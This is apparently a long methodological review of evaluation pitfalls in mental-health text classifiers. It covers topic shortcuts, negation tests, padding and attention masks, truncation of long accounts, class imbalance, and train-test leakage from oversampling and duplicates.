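A score of 100% on scrambled text looks strange until one considers what the scrambling does. Suppose half the sentences in r/AnxietyDepression contain something telling, such as a symptom or a medicine. In real posts these sentences cluster. One person fills a whole post with them, while another writes eight sentences about a landlord and never mentions mental health, so the classifier takes that second post for a control. Pooling breaks up the clusters. If a share $q$ of all sentences is telling, a new post made of $k$ random sentences contains none of them with probability

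$$(1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.5$ and $k = 8$, 0.4% of shuffled posts would have no telling sentence. If 4% of the original posts had none, shuffling would remove nine tenths of these difficult cases.

Each new post is a blend of posts from its class, so the unusual ones disappear. The food posts are averaged in the same way, which makes the two classes even easier to separate. The classifier reaches 100% on these artificial texts, so the figure can't show how well it would judge a person.

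Blending doesn't fully explain the results, because it should have helped both models on personal stories. Only MentalBERT improved, and its gain of 0.7 points is within the sampling error. BERT lost 1.1 points, perhaps because the disjointed texts were unlike anything in its training data.

Within-post shuffling is the more informative test, because each text still comes from one writer. It lowered BERT's score on personal stories by 1.5 points, or about 46 posts. Tang and colleagues conclude both that the logical connection between sentences is crucial for telling these groups apart and that the models stay accurate when the order is disrupted. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the small drop better supports the second. Even that drop may have another cause, because about half the posts exceed the 128-token limit and shuffling changes which of their sentences reach the model.

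The published p-values for BERT on personal stories appear to be swapped between the two shuffling tests. Within-post shuffling is listed with a t statistic of −3.00 and a p-value of 0.05, and cross-post shuffling with −1.79 and a p-value below 0.01. With thousands of posts, those t statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.003 and 0.07. The same swap occurs for the anxiety, suicide and bipolar forums. The claim that cross-post shuffling had the more significant effect on BERT is therefore probably backwards.

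Tang's (2026) University of Missouri dissertation, *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, presents the same experiments again, with the same conclusions and misplaced p-values. It adds a proposal but no new tests of these classifiers. Tang suggests that universities could use these methods to scan short student posts for early signs of distress, then examine worrying cases more closely. Most student posts are presumably not about mental health. A topic detector would miss a depressed student who writes only about coursework, and might well flag a healthy one who is revising for a psychology exam.

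### Tests that can tell illness from topic

A more revealing approach is to write pairs of texts that differ in one way that should change the score, then check whether it moves in the right direction. Software engineers test programs in a similar way, without looking inside them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted this idea to language models and called the method CheckList. It has separate tests for abilities such as handling negation, following the order of events and keeping track of who did what.

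The following invented pairs apply this to depression.

| What the pair tests | Should score lower | Should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | "I volunteer on a depression helpline. Last night was long, but I love the work." | "I volunteer on a depression helpline. I used to love the work, and now I feel nothing about it, or about anything." |
| Negation | "I have not felt hopeless since the crash." | "I have felt hopeless since the crash." |
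| Someone else's illness | "My brother has stopped eating and sees no future. I cook for him every evening." | "I have stopped eating and see no future. My brother cooks for me every evening." |
| Recovery | "Two years ago I couldn't get out of bed. Since last spring I have been well." | "Two years ago I was well. Since last spring I haven't been able to get out of bed." |
| No clinical terms | "I let the phone ring because I was in the bath. I called everyone back after dinner." | "I let the phone ring. After a while people stop calling, and that is a relief." |

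The two versions in the recovery pair use nearly the same words, so a classifier that only counts words will give them almost equal scores. In the pair about the brother, the first version should score lower than the second, but it needn't score zero because carers can be depressed too.

Invented sentences cannot replace real controls who write about the same topic. Developers could recruit mental-health forum users whom clinicians have found to be well, or they could ask everyone the same question. PREVIA's developers had every patient explain how they came to be in the emergency department.

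#### Published results

The clearest results are for negation, which the models handled poorly. In *DECK* (2022), Novikova and Shkaruta ran 23 tests on BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, after fine-tuning them on two sets of tweets and on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. In 17 of the tests, they added a sentence to a text and measured how this changed the model's confidence that the writer was depressed. One test used "I never think about killing myself" and two other reassuring sentences. A model failed if its confidence rose by more than 0.1.

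RoBERTa passed this test in only 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the training data. The version with the 61% pass rate had classified all 57 tweets in its ordinary test set correctly. In the opposite test, where Novikova and Shkaruta added an explicit wish to die, RoBERTa's confidence in depression dropped by more than 0.1 in 22% to 27% of cases. Across models and datasets, results on the added-sentence tests had no significant correlation with standard measures such as accuracy. The DAIC-WOZ figures are weaker evidence because RoBERTa barely beat chance on the unmodified interviews.

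Developers could also test negation on sentences from real posts. ReDSM5 is a collection of Reddit posts in which a psychologist marked individual sentences for symptoms of depression. According to *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, 427 of ReDSM5's 2,058 annotations mark a symptom as absent. The researchers in that study left these annotations out when they trained their symptom classifier.

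The nearest evidence on posts about other people's illnesses comes from Jin and colleagues, who used a large language model to find posts that gave evidence of a diagnosis or treatment. Three researchers then judged 200 of the posts it had classified, without seeing its answers. The 12 false positives were mostly posts by carers or posts with general information, especially about autism. The task was to detect evidence of a diagnosis or treatment, not depression, but the errors on carers' posts are the kind that the pair about the brother is meant to catch.

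Hassan compared a style-based model with a vocabulary model on 800 posts about stress. The style-based model correctly classified 253 posts that the vocabulary model got wrong. In 195 of these, the vocabulary model had reported distress in posts that only contained stress words, such as advertisements or educational posts. In the other 58, it had missed distress that the writer expressed without such words. These counts exclude posts that only the vocabulary model classified correctly, so they do not show the net benefit.

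Identifying recovery requires labels that most datasets lack, because the forum where someone posts or a past diagnosis does not show how they are now. *ReDepress* (2025), on relapse in depression, has separate questions about whether the writer mentions a diagnosis, whether it was recent, and whether the writer has recovered or relapsed. Developers could borrow these questions.

#### Making the tests fair

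Any such test needs many pairs with varied wording. If a classifier passes 90 of 100 pairs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is still about plus or minus six points. Clinicians should agree beforehand on which version of each pair should score higher.

Word removal can stay in the set if developers choose the words by their influence on the model and compare the effect with deleting random words. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, made this comparison with a system that combines three BERT-type models to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. They looked at posts that the system classified correctly even though one of its models had failed. Deleting the five words on which the models differed most caused the system to misclassify 58% of these posts,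 compared with 12% when random words were deleted. Tang and colleagues did not test random deletion, so it is unclear how much of their 0.6 points came from removing the topic words and how much from damaging the sentences.

Developers should also keep the test sentences out of the training data. Novikova and Shkaruta added the sentences their models handled worst to the training data and got better results on other datasets. This may be a useful fix, but a model trained on a sentence can pass the test by memorizing it. Novikova and Shkaruta also warn that their tests are better at finding faults than at proving strengths. A classifier that handles "I never think about killing myself" correctly may still misclassify a denial worded differently.

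## Text length, truncation and padding

In Tang and colleagues' Reddit study, the software truncated about half of the posts to 128 tokens and padded the rest. Padding does no harm in BERT if the code handles it correctly, but truncation removes text, sometimes including the only relevant sentence.

### Why inputs need one length

A graphics processor is fast because it handles many texts at once. It stores them in a grid with a row for each text and a column for each token position, so every row needs the same number of columns. Tang and colleagues trained on 32 posts at a time, so each batch was a grid of 32 rows by 128 columns. Developers can pad every text to a fixed limit or only to the longest text in its batch. The second option saves a lot of computing; in a pilot run by Kasa, Kasa and Negi (*Same Text, Different Prediction*, 2026), it cut the number of padded tokens to process by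 73.5%.

The attention mask is a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, as *SS-BERT* (2021) describes it in a study of toxic comments. To update token $i$, the model gives every token $j$ in the row a score $s_{ij}$ and turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij}+m_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,s_{il}+m_l}}$$

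Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the model computes from the two tokens' current vectors. The mask term $m_j$ is 0 for a real token and a large negative number for padding (−10,000 in the original BERT code). Since $e^{-10{,}000}$ is about $10^{-4343}$, far smaller than any positive number the processor can store, a padding token's weight rounds to zero.

Now suppose the mask is missing. A post of 128 tokens, roughly the median in Tang and colleagues' data, gets 172 padding tokens when the limit is 300. If all scores are equal, padding receives

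$$\frac{172}{128+172} \approx 0.57$$

or 57% of the attention, and the weight of each real token falls from 0.78% to 0.33%. Equal scores are the simplest case and probably not a realistic one. If padding tokens scored 3 lower than real ones, their share would be only 6%. On the other hand, short texts suffer more. The crash account from the first section has about two dozen tokens, so with a limit of 128 and equal scores it would lose 81% of the attention to padding.

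### Did padding dilute the Reddit posts?

Tang and colleagues preferred 128 tokens to 300 partly because they thought the extra padding could dilute "the meaningful content with irrelevant data", but they did not test this. Tang's later dissertation calls 128 tokens an "optimal balance" based on the same evidence.

If their code passed the mask in the usual way, the padding could not have diluted anything. Kasa and colleagues tested this by training classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topics, then changing only the length to which they padded each text. None of 176,778 predictions changed in BERT-type models with padding at the end, and none of 29,463 changed in ModernBERT, a newer variant. These texts were not about mental health, but the mask works the same way for any subject.

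GPT-2, an older model that processes text from left to right, changed 20.1% of its predictions in the same experiment, even though its mask was correct. Developers usually put padding before the text for such models, and GPT-2 counts padding tokens when it numbers positions. With 172 padding tokens in front, the first real word moves from position 1 to position 173, which changes the model's input. When Kasa and colleagues trained GPT-2 classifiers with positions that counted only real tokens, the effect disappeared, and it returned when they restored the old numbering. BERT also counts padding tokens, but padding at the end doesn't change the positions of the real ones.

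The differences that Tang and colleagues wanted to explain were small, about two points at most. The largest drop, for BERT on the mixed posts, is bigger than the sampling error of the test set, so it may need an explanation. One possible explanation is chance in training, since fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different classifiers, and they report only one result for each setting.

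The longer limit added text as well as padding. About half the posts gained words that the 128-token limit had cut off, and some of these may have been misleading. Tang and colleagues also used the same training settings at every length, and these may have suited 128 tokens better.

MentalBERT's drop may have a further cause. *Domain-specific Continued Pretraining of Language Models for Capturing Long Context* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's extra pretraining on mental-health posts used sequences of only 128 tokens, so it got no extra training on later positions. This can't be the main cause, though, because BERT had the largest drop.

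### How padding and length get into results

The simplest fault is a missing mask. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, the model treats padding as real input if the developer forgets to pass the mask. A classifier fine-tuned with the same fault may have learned to discount padding. A mismatch is more dangerous, for instance when the research code used a mask and the clinic's software does not. If that software pads each text to the longest one in its batch, a patient's score will depend on how much other patients wrote.

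Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, measured how unmasked padding affects ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put between 0 and 128 padding tokens before each prompt and set the mask so that the models processed the padding as real input. Four padding tokens made answers much worse in both Llama 2 models and in an early Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The smaller Llama 2 model still answered "Are you a human?" sensibly with four padding tokens, but returned nothing with eight and gibberish with sixteen. The Gemma models maintained their answer quality at every amount tested. In Llama 3.1, padding also increased social biases in some categories and reduced them in others, and large amounts weakened its refusal of harmful requests.

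All of these effects come from a masking error, so they don't support the idea that correctly masked padding dilutes a text. Himelstein and colleagues tested no BERT-type classifier, and there are two reasons to expect smaller effects in one. First, a chat model generates one token at a time, each based on its earlier output, so an early mistake affects everything after it, whereas a classifier makes a single pass. Second, the chat models had been trained with masked padding and were given unmasked padding for the first time in the experiment. The error affected even similar models very differently, so a developer can't guess how much a masking error matters, and this applies to BERT too.

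Padding can still affect a classifier's output when the attention mask is correct. The mask stops real tokens from drawing on padding, but the padding positions still have their own vectors. Some classifiers average all the vectors instead of using the classification token's vector. For the 128-token post in a 300-token row, 57% of the vectors in that average would belong to padding. Averaging only the real tokens' vectors avoids this.

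Other developers add another network on top of BERT, such as an LSTM, which reads the vectors in order. Unless the code marks where the text ends, this network will also process 172 padding vectors after the last real word, and its final state may depend more on the padding than on the text.

#### Length as a shortcut

Through any of these faults, the amount of padding shows the classifier how long the text was. That matters because length often differs between the groups. Hasan and Saquer (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, give average lengths for several collections of Reddit posts:

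| Posts | Average characters | Control posts | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex PTSD | 1,840 | Politics, cycling, sport, confidence | 794 |
| Depression | 1,524 | The same | 794 |
| Bipolar disorder | 894 | Other mental-health and general forums | 959 |
| Suicidal ideation | 851 | Other mental-health and general forums | 1,053 |

A classifier that learned to associate longer text with illness from the first two rows would make errors on the last one. The direction of the length gap depends on which forums the researchers chose as controls.

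A classifier can detect a text's length even when padding is masked correctly. BERT, for example, places a separator token after the last word, and the position of that token shows where the text ends. *SMHD* (2018) describes a collection of Reddit posts by people who reported a diagnosis and by a control group, whose posts are shorter. It suggests truncating posts to remove this cue, but truncation only partly removes it. With a limit of 128 tokens, posts of 200 and 400 words look equally long, but a post of 50 words still looks short. Matching the two groups on length before training is more thorough.

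Length may carry some information about health. In a study of spoken answers, Rutowski, Harati and colleagues (2025, *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification*) found that people with high depression scores spoke more slowly, but only by about five words per minute. In a clinic, how much somebody writes also depends on the form, the keyboard and the time available, none of which indicates illness.

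### What truncation removes

The first 370 words of an invented 400-word account describe a crash and then the writer's complaints about the insurance company. The account ends: "Most nights I am back in the car. I wake up shouting and I have stopped driving, and I haven't told anyone because I don't know what I would say."

At about 1.3 tokens per word, the account comes to 520 tokens. BERT adds two special tokens, so a limit of 128 leaves 126 for the text, or about 97 words. By default, the software keeps the start of the text. The classifier's input would then include the man's anger with his insurer but not his nightmares, so even a perfect model could not detect them. With the full limit of 512 tokens, the account would lose only its last eight words, starting at "because".

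Truncation also damages training. If a clinician has diagnosed this man with PTSD, his account carries the label "condition" even after the software has cut off every mention of his symptoms. The classifier then learns to associate insurance complaints with PTSD.

How often this happens depends on the texts. *Multi-class Categorization of Reasons behind Mental Disturbance in Long Texts* (2023) estimates that 512 tokens hold about 200 to 400 words. In its collection of Reddit posts, 33% were longer than 200 words and 12% were longer than 400. The 553 research interviews in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) were much longer, averaging 2,955 words, of which BERT could process perhaps an eighth at once.

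Developers have several ways to handle a long account. The table applies them to the insurance example with a limit of 128 tokens.

| Method | What the classifier reads | The final 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Words 1–97 | Lost |
| Keep the end | Words 304–400 | Kept |
| Keep half of each | Words 1–48 and 353–400 | Kept |
| Split and pool | All 400 words, in five pieces | Kept, but divided between two pieces |
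| Long-input model | All 400 words together | Kept |

#### Start or end

Rutowski and colleagues, at the company Ellipsis Health, give the best reason not to keep only the start of a text. Participants answered several questions aloud and then filled in the PHQ-8. In answers of 150 to 200 words, the first 60% was less informative than the rest, by 6% on the AUC scale. People also tended to give their shortest answer first and to say more as the session went on. An average session had about 565 words, so a classifier that kept only the first 97 would usually miss the end of the first answer and everything after it. AUC fell sharply below 30 to 50 words and kept rising until a session reached about 1,000. The systems were older than those in use now and the labels came from a questionnaire, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

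In written posts the difference looks smaller. *DeepLearningBrasil@LT-EDI-2023* (Garcia, Gomes and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry in a competition to sort Reddit posts into three levels of depression. With a limit of 512 tokens, macro-F1 was 0.616 when the model was given the start of each long post, 0.606 when it was given the end and 0.618 when it was given half of each. But only 7.6% of the posts were over the limit, so the choice didn't change the text of the rest. If the measure were plain accuracy and the whole 1.2-point gap between the best and worst scores came from the long posts, the gap among those posts would be about 16 points. The gap could also be due to chance in training, and we can't tell which from the overall scores.

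The idea of keeping both ends of a long text comes from *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), where keeping the first 128 and last 382 tokens gave the best results on film reviews and Chinese news articles. Reviewers often state their verdict at the end, but a person may describe a trauma anywhere in a narrative, including the middle, which this method discards.

#### Splitting and pooling

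Splitting keeps every word, but the classifier has to combine the pieces. In the insurance account, the break between the fourth and fifth pieces falls inside the disclosure, which is why developers usually let pieces overlap. Averaging the pieces gives the 370 words about insurance most of the influence. Flagging anyone with a single suspicious piece has the opposite problem. If each piece from a healthy person has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the pieces are independent, an interview of eight pieces has a chance of

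$$1-(1-0.05)^8 \approx 0.34$$

so a third of healthy people would be flagged.

Zhu and colleagues split interviews into pieces, and their fine-tuned RoBERTa model combined the pieces' vectors before classifying. They had diagnoses from separate structured clinical interviews. The model found 79% of people with depression, but about three in four of the people it flagged did not have depression. The study didn't compare splitting with simple truncation, so it can't show whether splitting helped.

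They also gave the pieces to Llama 3 without fine-tuning, asked for a yes or no on each, and averaged the answers. The published rates imply these counts for depression:

| Length of piece | Flagged, of 80 with depression | Flagged, of 473 without |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 76 | 459 |
| 1,024 tokens | 75 | 424 |
| 2,048 tokens | 68 | 375 |

Zhu and colleagues note that short pieces improve recall, but with 512-token pieces the model flagged 97% of the people without depression, which makes it useless for screening. Shorter pieces also raised recall and lowered accuracy for PTSD and anxiety.

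#### Models that read longer texts

Longformer reduces computation by letting most tokens attend only to their neighbours, which allows inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. Ji and colleagues pretrained it further on mental-health posts to produce MentalLongformer. They tested this model on two collections, one for depression and one for suicide risk, in which each input joins many posts by one person.

When the input grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, F1 rose from 55% to 76% on the depression data and from 60% to 72% on the suicide data. The gain on the depression data overstates the benefit of longer input. MentalRoBERTa, which is limited to 512 tokens, already scored 70% there, and with 300 test cases the remaining six points could be chance. On the suicide data, no model limited to 512 tokens scored above about 60%, so the 12-point advantage is more convincing. Training was unstable, however. The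 ordinary Longformer dropped from 75% to 63% on the depression data when the input grew from 2,560 to 3,072 tokens, then recovered to 75% at 4,096.

These gains came from reading more posts by the same person and might be smaller for a single long narrative. A model that reads the whole account is still the safest choice if there is enough computing power. For accounts of up to about 400 words, raising BERT's limit to 512 tokens is usually enough. Clinics can also ask for several shorter answers instead of one long one. Rutowski and colleagues got better results this way with the same total number of words, provided each answer had at least 30 to 50 words.

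### Three checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can test for padding faults in an afternoon by padding a few hundred texts of under 128 tokens to 128, 300 and 512 tokens and comparing the scores. Scores are more useful than labels here because a score can cross a clinic's threshold while the label at 0.5 stays the same. With full-precision arithmetic, BERT's scores should agree to at least four decimal places. Lower precision can make the comparison less reliable. In Kasa and colleagues' experiments with a 16-bit format, changing the batch size alone moved one prediction's probability by 57 percentage points.

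The reviewer should then remove the mask and repeat the test. If the scores still don't change, the test may not be changing the padding. The reviewer should also check that the classifier's outputs are still sensible. When Kasa and colleagues corrected the position numbers of fine-tuned GPT-2 models without retraining them, the padding effect nearly vanished, but five of the 15 models then put every text in the same category.

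Evaluators can check for truncation by scoring the start, middle and end of each long text separately and counting how many people are flagged on one part but not another. They can then insert the same disclosure, such as 30 words about nightmares, at different points in a neutral account. The disclosure should raise the score wherever it appears. If it no longer does so beyond a certain word, the classifier is truncating the text there.

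Developers should report sensitivity and specificity by text length, with the number of people in each length band and a separate row for truncated texts. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of cases among texts that fit within its limit but only 50% among longer ones. If 7.6% of the cases have texts over the limit, as in Garcia and colleagues' posts, overall sensitivity is still 87%, which hides the much lower sensitivity for people who wrote the most. The same table should include a model that uses only the word count. If it performs nearly as well as the full classifier, much of the reported accuracy may come from length.

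## Unbalanced data, duplicates and leakage between training and test sets

A classifier's published score can be far too high even when the labels are sound and the classifier reads every text in full. In most datasets one category greatly outnumbers the others, which inflates some measures of performance. Researchers often respond by adding copies of texts from the rarer categories. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same text end up in both the training set and the test set.

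### What accuracy hides

*AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) lists a Reddit collection with 9,210 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression and 107,274 controls. The table applies two hypothetical classifiers to these users. One flags nobody, and the other correctly flags 70% of the depressed users and wrongly flags 8% of the controls.

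| | Flags nobody | Finds 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed users flagged | 0 | 6,447 |
| Depressed users missed | 9,210 | 2,763 |
| Controls flagged | 0 | 8,582 |
| Controls not flagged | 107,274 | 98,692 |
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

As with the PREVIA patients, flagging nobody gives high accuracy, and here the accuracy is even higher than a useful classifier's. The useful classifier has the higher macro-F1, because flagging nobody gives an F1 of 0 for depression, which counts for half of the average.

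F1 for the "condition" category alone can be misleading. In one of Hassan's Reddit datasets, 88% of the posts carry the positive label, so a rule that flags every post would have an F1 of 0.94 for that category but a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can also differ widely for a real model. Ajayi, Kachweka and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying*, fine-tuned MentalBERT to sort posts into ten categories. Its accuracy was 92% and its macro-F1 was 0.76. Two large categories, "suicide" and "non-suicide", made up 5,106 of the 6,000 test posts, while personality disorder had 20. If the model had put 1% of the suicide posts into the personality-disorder category, those 26 errors would have outnumbered the genuine personality-disorder posts but barely changed the accuracy.

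### Weights, copies and synthetic texts

Class weights change the loss without changing the data. The Reddit collection above has 11.6 controls for every depressed user, so a developer could make each error on a depressed user count 11.6 times as much. Random oversampling has a similar effect, but the developer copies the depressed users' texts until the categories are equal in size. Undersampling discards texts from the larger category instead. Ajayi and colleagues had 116,027 suicide posts and trained on 2,400 of them.

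A method called SMOTE, dating from 2002, creates new examples. It takes an example $x_i$ from the rare category, picks one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same category, and places a new example at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

This method works on numbers, such as word counts. Developers can also make variants of the texts themselves by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping and deleting words at random. Ajayi and colleagues turned 714 posts on personality disorder into 2,387 this way. A variant keeps the label of its original even if the meaning has changed. For example, random deletion can remove the "not" from "I have not slept properly since March", in the crash account, and reverse its meaning.

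Balancing the categories raises the scores for the rare one. Suppose a model's scores were accurate before balancing and gave a user a 20% chance of belonging to the depressed group, or odds of 0.25. Balancing multiplies the odds by 11.6, to 2.9, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.74. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags everyone whose real chance is above about 8%. It finds more cases and raises more false alarms, but in this ideal case it ranks the users exactly as before. Keeping the original model and lowering the threshold to 0.08 would flag the same people.

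Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None of these methods improved how well the models ranked patients by risk. AUC fell by between 0.002 and 0.01 on average, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE did little harm to the probabilities in five other datasets, but undersampling did great harm where one category was 70 times the size of the other. Adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies repaired much of the damage. Both studies used tables of measurements rather than narratives, so they are only indirect evidence about BERT.

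Synthetic variants may be more useful when a category has very few texts. Boulila and colleagues trained a word-count model on Reddit posts about four conditions, with only 350 original training posts for schizophrenia. Adding variants to the training set raised macro-F1 from 0.489 to 0.748, and F1 for schizophrenia from 0.06 to 0.68. They did not compare this with adjusting thresholds, which might have produced part of the gain.

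### Copying before splitting

Suppose the crash account is one of a few PTSD posts in a dataset, and a developer makes seven copies of each PTSD post before setting aside a test set.

1. The dataset now holds eight identical records of the crash account, all labelled "PTSD".
2. The software shuffles all the records and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. On average, six or seven of the eight go into training and one or two into the test.
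3. The model trains on the account and its label six or seven times in every pass through the data.
4. In the test, the model gets the same account again. It can answer correctly from memory, and the developer counts this as a success at recognizing PTSD.

If a text exists in $m$ copies, the chance that a copy in the test set has at least one twin in the training set is

$$1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}$$

The chance that a test text also has a copy in the training set is 80% if the text has a single duplicate and more than 99.99% if there are eight copies. The test set also has an artificial mix of categories, which raises precision for the rare categories even if the model has memorized nothing.

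Synthetic variants leak in the same way, because replacing two words in the crash account with synonyms barely changes it. If SMOTE is applied before the split, a new training example can lie between a training text and a test text. Cutting long posts into pieces before the split can also cause leakage, since pieces with the same writer, story and label can end up in both sets.

The error is well known in other fields. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, traced near-perfect predictions of premature birth to oversampling before the split. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes a reanalysis of 11 papers on predicting premature birth, which found early oversampling to be the most likely cause in all of them. The error is still common. Intharah, Makjaroen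 and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, estimate from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting it. Other kinds of leakage are common too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

### From 0.96 to 0.67

Hammad and Rababah (2026), in *Domain-informed density extraction for robust mental health classification*, measured how the error affects results on mental-health posts. They took Reddit posts of at least 500 words from six communities and processed them in two orders. In the faulty order, they cut the posts into pieces, oversampled the rarer categories and then split the pieces into training and test sets. In the corrected order, they split whole posts first, cut up each set separately and oversampled only the training set. The table gives macro-F1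 for whole posts.

| Model | Oversampled, then split | Split, then oversampled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.960 | 0.670 | −0.290 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.834 | 0.633 | −0.201 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.658 | −0.028 |

Hammad and Rababah's headline result, a fall from 0.96 to 0.67, applies only to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can memorize individual texts. Logistic regression, which has one weight per category for each word or word pair, lost less than three points. The leak inflated XGBoost's lead over logistic regression from about one point to 27, which would have misled anyone choosing between the models.

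Because the faulty order leaked both pieces and copies, the effect of each can't be separated. There is also no result for MentalBERT in the faulty order. In the corrected order, with five categories instead of six, it scored between 0.77 and 0.79, depending on which parts of a post it received. With about 110 million weights, MentalBERT can presumably memorize texts too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

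### An audit of 262,276 posts

Some datasets contain duplicates even before augmentation. *On-device Federated Learning in Smartphones for Detecting Depression from Reddit Posts* (2024) reports that a public collection on depression severity had 8,891 training texts, only 2,720 of them distinct. Its development set, which researchers use to compare models, had 4,481 distinct texts. Merging the two sets and removing duplicates left 7,006 texts, so about 195 were apparently in both. In the next edition, which Garcia and colleagues used, 2% of the examples were still duplicates.

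Boulila and colleagues looked for less obvious copies. They merged five public collections and kept posts in the anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation categories. The resulting 262,276 records included 113,081 synthetic variants, made by replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random. They then split the records at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and checked the 26,228 test records in two ways.

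One check compared the wording of test and training records. It split each text into overlapping five-word sequences, then divided the number of different sequences two texts shared by the number of different sequences found in either. It flagged test records that scored at least 0.8 against any training record, a total of 7,622 (29.1%).

This check is easy to evade. A text of 100 words has 96 windows, and replacing one word changes up to five of them. If $k$ replaced words are far enough apart, the ratio is

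$$\frac{96-5k}{96+5k}$$

which is 0.81 for two replacements and 0.73 for three. Three synonyms in 100 words are therefore enough to get a copy past the filter.

For the other check, Boulila and colleagues matched each variant to an original post. The merged file did not record which original a variant came from, so they treated the most similar original in the same category as its source. They counted a test record as linked if its original, or any variant of that original, was in the training set. They found 13,164 linked test records (50.2%), including 5,588 (30.0%) of the 18,606 that had passed the wording check.

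| Category | Original posts | Synthetic variants | Records per original | Test records linked to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 7.7 | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 3.7 | 94.7% |
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 70.0 | 100% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| All | 149,195 | 113,081 | 1.8 | 50.2% |

In the random split, the schizophrenia test set had no independent posts. Boulila and colleagues say that F1 for this category is close to 1 under such conditions. With a clean split, the individual models scored between 0.62 and 0.77.

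#### The rebuilt split

To remove the links, Boulila and colleagues divided only the original posts, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. They added the variants of training posts to the training set and discarded all other variants. The new test set had 22,380 posts, none of them synthetic. The wording check now flagged 0.4% of these, and a comparison of meaning flagged 0.8%. Leaving out the flagged posts hardly changed the results. Some variants may still be in the wrong set, because which original post each variant came from is inferred.

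Boulila and colleagues trained twelve models and used the validation set to choose a combination of three, averaging the scores of MentalBERT, MentalRoBERTa and an ordinary RoBERTa model. The combination's accuracy was 94.1%, but labelling every post "suicidal ideation" would have given 85.3%. Its macro-F1 was 0.844 (95% confidence interval 0.823 to 0.863), compared with 0.23 for that constant label. On posts that never named a condition, its macro-F1 was 0.792. The data contained no healthy controls, so these figures measure how well the combination sorts posts by type of problem, not how well it distinguishes ill people from well ones.

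Boulila and colleagues also report that combining three models improved macro-F1 by 0.021 over the single model they would have chosen from the validation results. Each of the four categories contributes a quarter of its own F1 improvement to this gain. The table gives those contributions, calculated before rounding.

| Category | Test posts | F1, single model | F1, three models | Contribution to the gain |
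|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 781 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.0010 |
| Depression | 2,432 | 0.740 | 0.758 | 0.0045 |
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.0150 |
| Suicidal ideation | 19,092 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.0005 |

Schizophrenia accounts for 0.015 of the 0.021 gain in macro-F1, or 71%, but has only 75 test posts. One of those posts affects macro-F1 roughly 250 times as much as a post about suicidal ideation. A few different answers could have changed the result considerably, and the 95% interval for schizophrenia's share of the gain runs from 27% to 91%. The other three categories improved by an average of 0.008, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Macro-F1 prevents a large category from hiding failures in a small one, but it also allows the category with the noisiest estimate to greatly influence the result.

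### When the same person is on both sides

The merged file had no usernames, so Boulila and colleagues could not check whether any writer had posts in both the training and test sets. Someone who posts ten times in r/depression supplies ten texts with the same label. If seven of them are in the training set, a model may learn to associate mentions of a particular landlord or cat, or the spelling "alot", with the "depression" label. It can then classify the other three, in the test set, by recognizing the writer.

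Utsa measured the effect for anxiety. F1 fell by about 0.7 points, from about 90% when posts were divided at random to 89.3% when all posts by one author stayed in the same set. Several features of the study kept the difference small. The 86,880 people in the anxiety group had written fewer than two posts each on average, so most could not appear in both the training and test sets. The model's 13 summary features are too few to identify many writers. The control posts also lacked consistent user identifiers, so Utsa could not reliably separate their authors.

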